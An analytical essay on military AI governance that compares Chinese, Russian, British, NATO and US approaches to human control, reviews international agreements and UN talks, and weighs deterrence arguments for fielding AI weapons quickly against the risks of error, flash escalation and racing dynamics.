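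Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found much concern about poor data and commanders who do not understand AI, but little about escalation or losing control of AI. Takagi had found both fears in PLA Daily's 2023 articles, including the fear that operations could move too fast for political leaders. The way Bresnick's papers were selected explains part of the difference, but not Takagi's result, since Takagi read every theory article from that year. Perhaps Chinese writers had moved on from whether to use AI to how to use it, although Rong and Hu's article appeared in the middle of the period the RAND team covered.

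Chinese diplomats make firmer promises than Chinese officers do. In a position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for human control of weapons and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. In March 2026, a defence ministry spokesman said that "human primacy must be upheld" in military AI when asked about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' models (China Daily, 2026). His answer required no concession from Beijing. China has not published a procedure comparable to Directive 3000.09 showing which official must approve an autonomous weapon, or on what evidence.

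### Party control and delegation to machines

The PLA is the army of the Chinese Communist Party, which has spent decades making sure that no one else commands it. This seems to give the Party a strong reason not to hand decisions to machines, especially on the front line, where a drone that picks its own targets would take a decision away from the centre.

At headquarters, the same concern for control could favour machines. By early 2026 Xi's purges had left the seven-seat Central Military Commission with two members, himself and a career disciplinary official who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim thinks that Xi distrusts his generals and hopes AI can make up for those he removed. He cites a *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), which suggested that China's leaders may turn to decision-support software because they consider the officer corps "weak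 and inexperienced". Software controlled by a trusted few in Beijing is also easier to monitor than several hundred generals. CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* concluded that intelligentization aims at highly centralised command, and pointed out that an enemy could exploit this. If American jamming cut Chinese units off from central command, they would have to wait, decide for themselves or let their machines decide.

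Purges may also corrupt the data used to train military AI. An officer who has seen his superiors disappear has good reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness, and software trained on his reports will learn the exaggeration. Lim notes that this matters much less for systems trained on sensor data, such as those that track submarines. In more than a hundred of the newspaper's articles on AI and data integrity, he found none that linked false reporting under political pressure to the quality of military AI. The newspaper could hardly have printed such an article, so the lack of one does not show that officers have missed the problem.

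### What China buys and what it fields

Procurement records suggest that the PLA is moving quickly. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul studied thousands of its purchase requests and concluded, in Lim's summary, that it is building prototypes for targeting, cyber operations, undersea tracking and decision support. These requests are better evidence of intent than a newspaper column because the PLA has set money aside for them. But they do not show that a prototype worked, that troops received it or that it fires without human approval.

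Evidence of what China has fielded is even weaker. According to NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, outsiders cannot accurately measure how far AI has spread through Chinese forces because they lack systematic and reliable information. China paraded many uncrewed systems through Beijing in September 2025, but a parade doesn't show whether their software requires an operator to approve every shot or none. The NBR study also describes AI-enabled battlefield command as a distant prospect.

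The White House's claim is therefore wrong about Chinese writing, in which human control is a standard theme, and unproven about Chinese practice. An American planner might reasonably prepare for the PLA to drop its stated limits in a war, but that possibility doesn't establish that the PLA has no limits.

### Russia

There is less public evidence on Russia. According to an April 2026 CSIS analysis cited in Takahama's *Why Do Great Powers Struggle Against Smaller States?* (2026), Russia treats uncrewed systems and AI as two of its main military priorities. This account is second-hand and does not cover oversight. At the UN, Russian diplomats accept that people should control autonomous weapons but want each state to decide how. Jamming in Ukraine often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, which gives both Russia and Ukraine a practical reason to loosen human control, so Russian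 attitudes to oversight are not the only source of pressure.

### Britain and NATO

Britain also wants to move fast. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network that would let any sensor pass a target to the weapon best placed to hit it. The review also called for officials to sign contracts for fast-changing commercial technology within three months.

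The Ministry of Defence had issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, seven months earlier. Each major defence organisation must name a senior officer accountable for its use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks from the start, record how they built and tested a system, and keep checking it once it is in service. They must send the riskiest projects to higher levels for approval, up to ministers if necessary. British lawyers also review new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol binds Britain but not the United States.

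A British team that built the fast headquarters' software would therefore have to document its error rate, and a named person would have to accept it. The officer with twelve minutes per file would get less help, because British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". The two British documents may also conflict. A team that designs a system itself can easily assess risks from the start, but a team with three months to buy a finished product will depend heavily on the supplier's own tests.

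NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It revised its AI strategy in July 2024, partly because of advances in generative AI, but kept the principles. NATO now urges members to adopt AI faster and make their systems work together, and it plans a network of test facilities across the alliance. Shared testing would help members learn how often each other's software is wrong, which matters because one country's software may soon choose a target for another country's missile.

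NATO has few weapons of its own and cannot penalise a member that skips tests. It does buy software, and in 2025 it acquired Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supports targeting and planning, about six months after stating the requirement. Every member, including the United States, approved both versions of the NATO strategy. Hegseth's department is therefore committed to reliability under that strategy, even though its own policy accepts "imperfect alignment". NATO's reliability principle sets no threshold, and neither does NSPM-11's requirement for steerability.

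### Who has agreed to what

None of the international agreements on military AI limits a weapon in law.

| Agreement | Who joined | What binds | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, including the US; not China or Russia | Political promise only | Whether states publish policies |
| REAIM summit document, February 2026 | 45 states by July 2026; not the US, China or Russia | Political promise only | What states choose to share |
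| US-China nuclear statement, November 2024 | The US and China | The two leaders' word | Nothing inside either command system |
| US-China AI channel, September 2026 | The US and China | No public limits on weapons | Whether the two sides meet |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Parties to a 128-member convention | Two more years of work | Whether a text appears |

American diplomats launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued its final version that November. Endorsing states promise to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff to resist automation bias, test systems throughout their service life and keep the ability to switch them off. These promises cover three of the four checks but not supplier limits. The first version also included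 a promise of human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version did not. A government that endorsed the declaration and then cut back its testing would not break any law, and other states would probably not find out.

China and the United States both supported the call to action at the 2023 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, but both declined to sign the declaration at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña. China had also stayed out of the "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña initially signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The signatories affirmed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. Governments are also to share information on their national oversight, but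 only "where consistent with national security".

The official list of endorsers of REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including Britain, Ukraine and 24 of NATO's 32 members. Poland and the three Baltic states are not on it, although Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, are. More than 60 countries had endorsed the Seoul document. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, doubts whether there will be another summit.

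The agreement between the United States and China is much narrower. When Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only limit on military AI that the two countries have publicly accepted together. It does not cover the steps before that decision, so a president could still make the decision himself after an AI system had wrongly warned him of incoming missiles. Some writers in Bresnick's study worried about using AI for such warnings because no one could explain a warning in time. NSPM-11 appears to have ended a similar rule for American forces, though other nuclear policies may preserve it.

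In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither is known to restrict military systems. The channel could help if an American drone fired on a Chinese ship by mistake and Washington needed to explain quickly. But Beijing would have to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

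### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The most ambitious talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted by consensus a report that included elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, according to a UN transcript. The experts left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. An earlier draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), described an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

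That question dominated the convention's review conference in November. Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked a deal. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts will recommend whether it should be binding, so a treaty is still possible, as the UN's disarmament chief stressed in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

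The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It also reminded states that 163 of them had backed negotiations a month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that governments had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

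China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must be lethal and operate without human intervention or control "during the entire mission process", according to a glossary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. The full Chinese definition also requires that no one can stop the weapon once it starts, that it kills indiscriminately, and that it learns to exceed its makers' expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch.

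American officials complain that rivals accept no limits, yet they oppose a treaty that might impose some. They argue that existing law already covers these weapons and that a treaty nobody can enforce would restrain only the states that obey it. Compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but the only difference between a drone that needs human approval to fire and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. Governments could keep tamper-proof records of who approved each strike and open them after a disputed attack, but they would then have to show foreigners how their weapons find targets, which few armed forces would do willingly.

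## The deterrence argument for moving fast

Officials who want military AI sooner usually begin by pointing to a rival. In October 2026 Hegseth spoke of a near-equal rival engaged in perhaps the largest military build-up in history. TRT Haber's *ABD Savunma Bakanı Hegseth*, a Turkish report on the speech, took him to mean China. New weapons can help prevent a war with such a rival only if they reach American troops before it decides to attack. Flournoy (2023), who ran Pentagon policy under President Obama, also warned that the United States could lose its military superiority unless the Pentagon adopted "responsible AI" faster. Unlike Hegseth, she did not rank speed above checks.

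Hegseth mentions deterrence only once in the January memorandum, where he says the Department of War's Project Grant is meant to change it from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The public text does not explain how, so the fuller argument has to come from other sources.

### Three meanings of speed

"Speed wins" can refer to quick decisions, quick fielding or quick learning. Quick decisions shorten the time between spotting a target and acting, which may be seconds or hours. Quick fielding shortens the months or years troops wait for a new system. Quick learning shortens the time it takes to fix a fault or counter a new enemy trick after discovering it.

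Hegseth wants all three. He tells the department to "weaponize learning speed" and to update software faster than the enemy can adapt. Another of his projects, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

But an armed force can have one kind of speed without the others. A ship's missile defence may fire within seconds of detecting a threat even though its makers spent ten years testing it. An army can give its staff a new model within 30 days and learn nothing if nobody records the mistakes. Quick decisions can even slow learning, since an officer with twelve minutes per file has little time to write down why a proposal was wrong.

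The plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command focus mainly on learning. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes an interim effort, Project Agincourt, that brings operators, engineers and companies together and moves money and decisions closer to front-line units. Realistic exercises, and combat where possible, will show which systems deserve rapid expansion. Combat is the most realistic test, but mistakes there can kill people.

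### Boyd's decision cycle

The case for quick decisions owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. In the Korean War, American F-86 jets fought Soviet MiG-15s that could out-climb, out-accelerate and out-turn them. *Non-Book Review*, an online essay on Boyd's lectures, explains that he thought a pilot wins by predicting the opponent's next move before the opponent can predict his, and that climb, acceleration and turning were the wrong measures.

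Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle, the "OODA loop", in which each side observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it has seen), decides and acts. A pilot who completes the cycle sooner changes the situation before his opponent has responded to the last change. The opponent then reacts to an outdated situation and falls further behind. In a slide reproduced in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), Boyd advises pilots to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". He expected this to confuse opponents, who could no longer form a mental picture that matched events.

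According to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) underpins the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and commanders of all its services. INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) warns, however, that people often reduce Boyd's work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins", although he hated oversimplification. A headquarters that strikes a hundred targets a day based on a mistaken view of the battlefield has a short loop but poor orientation. Unlike a pilot, an army has thousands of people observing, planning and acting at the same time, so it has no single loop to shorten. Its commander may also gain by waiting, for example until a convoy reaches open ground. Boyd's ideas support acting faster than a particular opponent while still understanding the situation, but they do not show that a faster decision is always better.

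### How speed could make an attack look hopeless

A defender can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate so harshly that attacking would not be worthwhile (deterrence by punishment), or by persuading the attacker that the attack would fail (deterrence by denial). Denial can be easier to believe because the defender only has to resist an invasion, whereas punishment may require it to start a wider war.

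Suppose an attacker plans to send 300 ships across a strait in three days and finish the conquest before anyone can help the defender. (All the numbers here are invented.) A headquarters that handles ten targets a day can attack 30 ships before the landing, while one that handles a hundred can attack all 300. The faster headquarters also needs enough weapons. If it had only 100 expensive missiles, it would run out on the first day.

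Cheap drones are meant to fill that gap. Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of a few advanced weapons and masses of drones. The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, up from $226 million the year before, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). Atlantic Council's *Eye to Eye in AI* also argues that drones cheap enough to lose can strengthen deterrence. These drones need some autonomy because few armed forces could train a pilot for each of several thousand drones, and the attacker would try to jam the pilots' signals.

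The defender only has to make a quick victory look impossible, even if the attacker may still expect to win a long war. To do that, the defender must have the drones before the attacker decides whether to attack, and must keep improving them because the attacker will be working on countermeasures.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) rejects much of this view. It argues that Western countries put too much faith in unmanned systems, and that human passions will make wars between machines easier to start and harder to finish. An attacker might accept losing 300 crewless boats much more readily than losing 300 crews. The essay relies on history and political theory rather than drone trials, so it gives reason to doubt that cheap machines will deter attacks but doesn't show that they fail to do so.

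### Defences that act faster than people

The case for autonomy is clearest in missile defence. A missile flying at 700 metres a second that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship reaches it in about 36 seconds. If twenty arrive together and one officer must approve each shot, she has less than two seconds per missile, so requiring her approval could mean losing the ship.

Armed forces have used partly autonomous weapons for defence since the 1980s, and at least 30 countries now operate them, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*. These weapons have a narrow job. Their use supports letting machines make some decisions quickly, but it does little to justify fielding machines untested.

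Faster machines might also give people more time. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that if early-warning software recognised a missile launch sooner, leaders would have longer to think before responding. But developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones to learn from.

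### Weighing delay against error

Hegseth's claim that delay is the larger risk is easier to examine as an inequality. Suppose a system is ready apart from T months of testing. Each month without it brings an expected loss of D, after allowing for the errors that even a tested version would make. The system's error rate is e0 before testing and eT afterwards. N is the number of times troops use it before someone fixes the faults that testing would have found, and H is the average harm per error. Fielding now is better if

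D × T > (e0 − eT) × N × H.

The left side is the cost of waiting, and the right side is the extra harm from skipping the tests.

In an invented example where D = 5 and T = 6, waiting causes a loss of 30. If testing would lower the error rate by 0.02 and H = 1, skipping the tests causes a loss of 0.02 per use, which reaches 30 at 1,500 uses. So the military should field the system now if it expects fewer uses than that, and test first if it expects more. A headquarters that used the system for a hundred strikes a day would reach 1,500 in 15 days, while one making ten strikes a day would take five months. Faster decisions that lead to more strikes therefore weaken the case for fielding the system quickly, unless the extra strikes also raise D.

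Deterrence strengthens the advocates' case. A weapon that successfully deters an attack is rarely fired, so N may stay close to zero, and almost any value of D then justifies fielding it untested. This argument holds only while peace lasts. If deterrence fails, N jumps within days and there is no time left to test.

D is also very hard to estimate. If a war would cause a loss of 10,000 units and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting in any month, the expected loss is 10 a month. If the new system halves that chance, D is 5, as above. If it lowers the chance by only a twentieth, D is 0.5 and waiting six months adds an expected loss of just 3, so testing is the better choice even at 1,000 uses. Which of the two risks is larger therefore depends on how well the system deters war.

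Officials can also reduce T. Perhaps four of the six months are spent waiting for signatures and a free test range. Without that queue, T falls to 2 and the loss from waiting falls from 30 to 10. At 1,000 uses, testing then becomes the better choice, whereas skipping it looked better before. Cutting bureaucracy can therefore strengthen the case for testing. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum cuts some of it by barring repeat safety reviews of an unchanged system.

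The tests also don't have to run their full length. Another month is worthwhile if the errors it prevents would do more harm than the delay. With D = 5, H = 1 and 5,000 expected uses, testing is worth continuing as long as another month removes at least one error per thousand uses.

Advocates can reply that the military should field a few hundred drones immediately and keep testing while troops report faults. This keeps the number in use small and provides some deterrence early. But a few hundred drones would deter less than several thousand, and someone would have to hold back the rest until the test results arrived.

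No one can know how much testing would reduce errors until someone runs the tests, and the harm can be enormous if a single mistake starts a war. CNAS (2026) considers the January strategy's urgency appropriate but expects alignment to become more important.

### From better models to better armies

Having the best AI models does not guarantee having the best army. Horowitz considers technological leadership "less than half the battle". According to his adoption capacity theory, how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it saw carrier planes mainly as spotters for the battleships' guns. The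 American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. In the mid-nineteenth century, all of Europe's armies had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia's was the first to work out how to combine them.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, who compares a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw has been wired shut.

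On this theory, armed forces will most easily adopt AI that doesn't require them to reorganize, such as software that sorts drone footage, which threatens nobody's career. Swarms that replace crewed aircraft are likely to meet resistance because they threaten the pilots who run the air force. Horowitz cites the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on a carrier, as an example of such resistance. Deterrence by denial depends heavily on the swarms, but Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models speeds up the adoption of AI that fits the existing structure, which is already easier.

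Advocates can fairly reply that Hegseth is also trying to change the organisation. The new command will have a four-star officer, and the department plans separate career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. Research that Horowitz cites found that promoting people with new skills is critical to military innovation. Horowitz also worries, in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, that American companies will make the breakthroughs while their government lags and China puts them to use sooner. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* thinks a three-month lead in models could vanish if the other side were better at using them in operations.

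Too much caution can also weaken an army. Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles and kept to muzzle-loaders, which probably hurt their army's performance. But those rifles were already mature and proven, so the case is weak evidence about whether to field unproven weapons.

### Whether rivals catch up

A lead in military AI deters rivals only while it lasts. Technologies with commercial uses usually spread fast, as railways did, and Horowitz expects this to limit the advantage of being first in most uses of AI. The leader would keep its advantage longer if the most important military systems came from secret defence research or needed computing power that few countries could afford. Hegseth is counting partly on data from two decades of American operations, which he says "no other military can replicate". But much of that data comes from wars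 against insurgents and may be of limited help against a modern fleet.

Cheap precision weapons have already spread widely. War on the Rocks notes that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, attack Red Sea shipping with Iranian one-way drones and versions they build themselves, costing shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars.

Advocates reply that imitation by rivals makes delay worse, since a country that pauses will face weapons it does not have. That is a sound reason not to fall behind, but keeping up offers much less than a lasting lead would.

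Deterrence by denial may not require a lead over rivals. Machine guns helped attackers when only one side had them, but the First World War became a stalemate when both sides had them, along with barbed wire. If drones work the same way, neither side could win quickly once a rival copied them, and both might be deterred. But if drones favour the attacker, as Rong and Hu fear, copying would make both sides less safe.

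### What the opponent can see

Deterrence depends on what the opponent believes. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that AI makes those beliefs hard to shape. A foreign analyst can count drones on a runway but cannot see how well their software finds ships. If the owner demonstrates the software, the opponent learns what to counter. The software can also learn quickly, so a rival that studied it in March may be wrong about it by June.

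A military can use exercises and real operations to show what its systems do without revealing their code, and the size of a fleet alone may impress an attacker. It can therefore signal its ability to defeat an attack more easily with a large fleet than with clever software.

The opponent must also believe it will be safe if it holds back. Lonergan argues that speed can make threats more credible but undermine this reassurance, because the opponent may doubt that anyone could stop a strike in time. Fear of losing at machine speed could even tempt one side to strike first.

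### Whether unreliable weapons deter

An untested weapon can deter an attacker who believes it works, but its owner may believe this too and take risks that the weapon's actual performance doesn't justify. Horowitz expects users to overrate a new technology at first, distrust it after disappointments, and judge it accurately only with experience. He thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads armed forces to deploy algorithms that still have serious safety and reliability problems. But he also thinks armed forces have a strong motive to avoid this, because a system with large safety flaws does not work well as a weapon.

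Advocates of cheap drones can answer that large numbers make up for individual failures. If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of stopping a missile and the failures are independent, three interceptors will stop it 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³ = 0.973). But three interceptors running the same software may all mistake the same decoy for the missile. In the worst case they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 70 per cent. An enemy who finds the flaw can exploit it every time. Testing against an opponent who tries to fool the software is the best way to find such flaws before an enemy does.

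Accidents can also cause the delay that speed-first strategies are meant to avoid. Horowitz warns of "adoption backsliding", in which early failures turn officials against a technology as a whole. In the invented example with 1,000 uses, suppose that skipping the tests creates a 20 per cent chance of an accident that halts the programme for a year. That adds an expected 2.4 months without the system, a loss of 12. The total expected loss from skipping the tests rises from 20 to 32, which is more than the 30 lost by waiting.

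## How speed and racing could cause war by mistake

Fast weapons can deter an attack, but Lonergan warned that they can also frighten an opponent into attacking first. A confrontation has what strategists call crisis stability when neither side gains by striking first. Without it, two governments that both want peace may still go to war. Strategists also worry about inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows in ways neither side chose.

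### When fear of an attack becomes a reason to attack

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the first problem for RAND in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two rational players could drive each other into war because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. A simplified version of the problem needs only two losses.

Suppose a side loses a if it strikes first, b if the other side strikes first, and nothing if both hold back. Let q be the probability it assigns to an attack by the other side. Waiting has an expected cost of q × b, while striking costs a whatever the other side was planning. The side therefore strikes if

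q × b > a, or q > a/b.

With a = 20 and b = 40, the threshold is 0.5, so a side strikes only if it thinks an enemy attack is more likely than not. Suppose both sides then get faster weapons that can disable more of the enemy's forces in the opening minutes. The side that strikes first now loses less (a = 10) because less of the enemy survives to hit back, and the side that is struck first loses more (b = 50). The threshold falls to 0.2, so each government will attack on a much weaker suspicion, even though neither has become more aggressive.

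Fear can also compound. Suppose one side sees a 15 per cent chance that its rival plans to attack. It waits, because that is below both thresholds. Then it considers that a rival with no such plan might still strike out of fear, and puts the chance of that at 10 per cent. The total is now 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.235, which is above the 0.2 threshold but well below the 0.5 one. The rival can do the same sum, and each side's fear then gives the other more reason to be afraid, which is the "multiplier" effect that Schelling examined.

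The usual remedy is a second-strike capability, meaning that enough nuclear weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. A state that strikes first then suffers almost as much damage as one that is struck first. With a = 38 and b = 40, the threshold is 0.95. Fast defences can also raise the threshold. If interceptors cut the damage from being struck first from 50 to 25, the threshold in the second example doubles to 0.4. Speed is therefore most dangerous in weapons that can disable the other side's forces.

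### Flash war

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears what he calls a "flash war", in which automated systems would react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalated before people could intervene. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) also warns of escalation, drawing on the Cold War. Altmann and Sauer belong to a group that campaigns for limits on armed robots.

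Two navies might both use automated patrol boats. One navy's boats jam any radar that locks on to them, and the other's treat jamming as the start of an attack and open fire. Each rule is reasonable by itself. Each navy may have tested its own boats thoroughly, but neither could test them against the other's secret software.

If each side answers every attack with one 50% larger, the tenth reply is about 58 times the size of the first attack (1.5 to the power of 10). When each reply takes two hours, the exchange lasts twenty hours and leaders have many chances to stop it, but when each takes two seconds, it is over in twenty seconds and nobody has time to intervene.

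The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another worsened a sudden fall in American share prices. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the market losses at about $1 trillion. Prices regained most of their losses that afternoon, after a five-second automatic pause in futures trading, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Battlefields have no such breakers, as Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018). No body equivalent to an exchange can halt two navies or reverse the sinking of a ship.

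The analogy with algorithmic trading exaggerates the speed of most fighting. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a cyberattack can take down a network in seconds, but that a missile exchange might last several hours and a ground invasion days or weeks. He thinks large-scale combat too fast for humans to control may be 30 or 40 years away, except in cyberspace. Most weapons also need someone's permission to fire, unlike trading algorithms, which have standing permission to trade. The 2010 crash shows that automated systems can interact in ways their owners never intended, but it is little evidence of how often weapons would do so.

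Governments may still feel pressure to give that permission in advance. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) describes how shrinking reaction times can make human approval or supervision a liability. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster but worse decisions.

### Less time for diplomacy

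In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had thirteen days to exchange letters and reach a settlement. Horowitz worries that governments may come to fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then let field commanders launch on their own authority, or adopt "launch on warning", which means firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles. Either policy saves time but leaves fewer chances to discover that the report was wrong. Hurried leaders are also more likely to rely on intuition than on deliberation.

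Horowitz addressed these problems in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk on the subject, says he examines two features of autonomous weapons, faster operation and less human control over battlefield choices. Either can cause trouble alone. A fast weapon under strict human control may still frighten an opponent who cannot see that control. A slow drone that picks its own targets may start a fight that nobody ordered. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that Horowitz saw a potentially "large risk" to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional war, because a country that fights at machine speed can lose faster as well as win faster.

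In a thought experiment retold in Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, he also imagined the Cuban blockade enforced by autonomous American ships that would fire automatically on any Soviet vessel that crossed the line. If Moscow believed this, the choice between war and peace would rest with the Soviet side, and its captains might turn back. But Moscow might take the threat for a bluff, since the Americans would struggle to prove that the ships were autonomous. In the actual crisis, Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through the line to give Khrushchev more time, which he could not have done if the ships had been programmed to enforce the blockade.

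Scharre argues that a captain who is told he may defend his ship but must not start a war can work out roughly what his superiors want. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he concedes that they might.

### AI and nuclear forces

AI could help one country find another's hidden nuclear weapons. Drones could follow mobile launchers, sensors in narrow straits could listen for submarines, and software could combine the data fast enough to guide an attack. A country that relied on those weapons for retaliation might use them before an enemy could destroy them.

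Such an attack would be extremely hard to carry out. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance per launcher, it is about 37 per cent. Launchers can also move while the attacker's missiles are in the air. Horowitz doubts that small underwater drones have the power and communications to track submarines in real time.

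Scharre calls a disarming strike "super unlikely" for similar reasons. He worries more that the defender may feel vulnerable, even if the attacker has no confidence that the strike would work. The defender might then build more weapons or prepare to fire sooner. Scharre thinks China's nuclear build-up is partly a reaction to American drones, satellites and other advances. The US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons does not address this fear, because it puts no limit on conventional drones that search for launchers.

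Horowitz expects governments that doubt their second-strike capability, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to take the greatest risks with automation. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, is a precedent. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and the system could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to lower-level officers in a bunker. Accounts disagree on how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

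A government might also automate its weapons to make its threats more believable, a motive unrelated to reaction time. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that a leader who threatens a suicidal war may well back down, whereas a machine will follow its program whatever the consequences. They tested the idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public, who read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. All three studies gave some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or more effective than threats that people would carry out, but the results were inconsistent. Survey answers are also a poor guide to what leaders would do in a real crisis.

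### What Petrov's decision can and cannot prove

In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. In Scharre's account, Petrov doubted the warning because the satellite system was new, he knew that new equipment often failed, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction, though he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. Sunlight glinting off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

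A leader who shared Petrov's estimate but had a launch threshold of 0.2 would have fired. In the few minutes he had, Petrov was able to call the radar stations and ask whether the sensors were at fault. A system programmed to launch on a satellite warning would have done neither. Horowitz fears that a future officer who trusts AI too much might believe the machine.

But one correct decision by Petrov does not show that people are reliable, since a coin toss would have been right half the time. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have doubted it too, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. People also cause false alarms, for example by loading the wrong tape into a warning system. Programmers could also write some of Petrov's reasoning into software, such as his doubt that a real attack would involve only five missiles.

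Scharre accepts that a modern AI system might have reached the same conclusion, but he questions how reliably it would do so, because there are no data on real surprise attacks to test it on. A fair comparison would need many officers and many systems judging the same warnings in exercises. Some warnings would have to represent real attacks, since an officer who dismisses every alarm would also have been right in 1983.

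### How a race can make everyone less careful

Competition can also make the systems themselves less safe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They suggest the model also applies to other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

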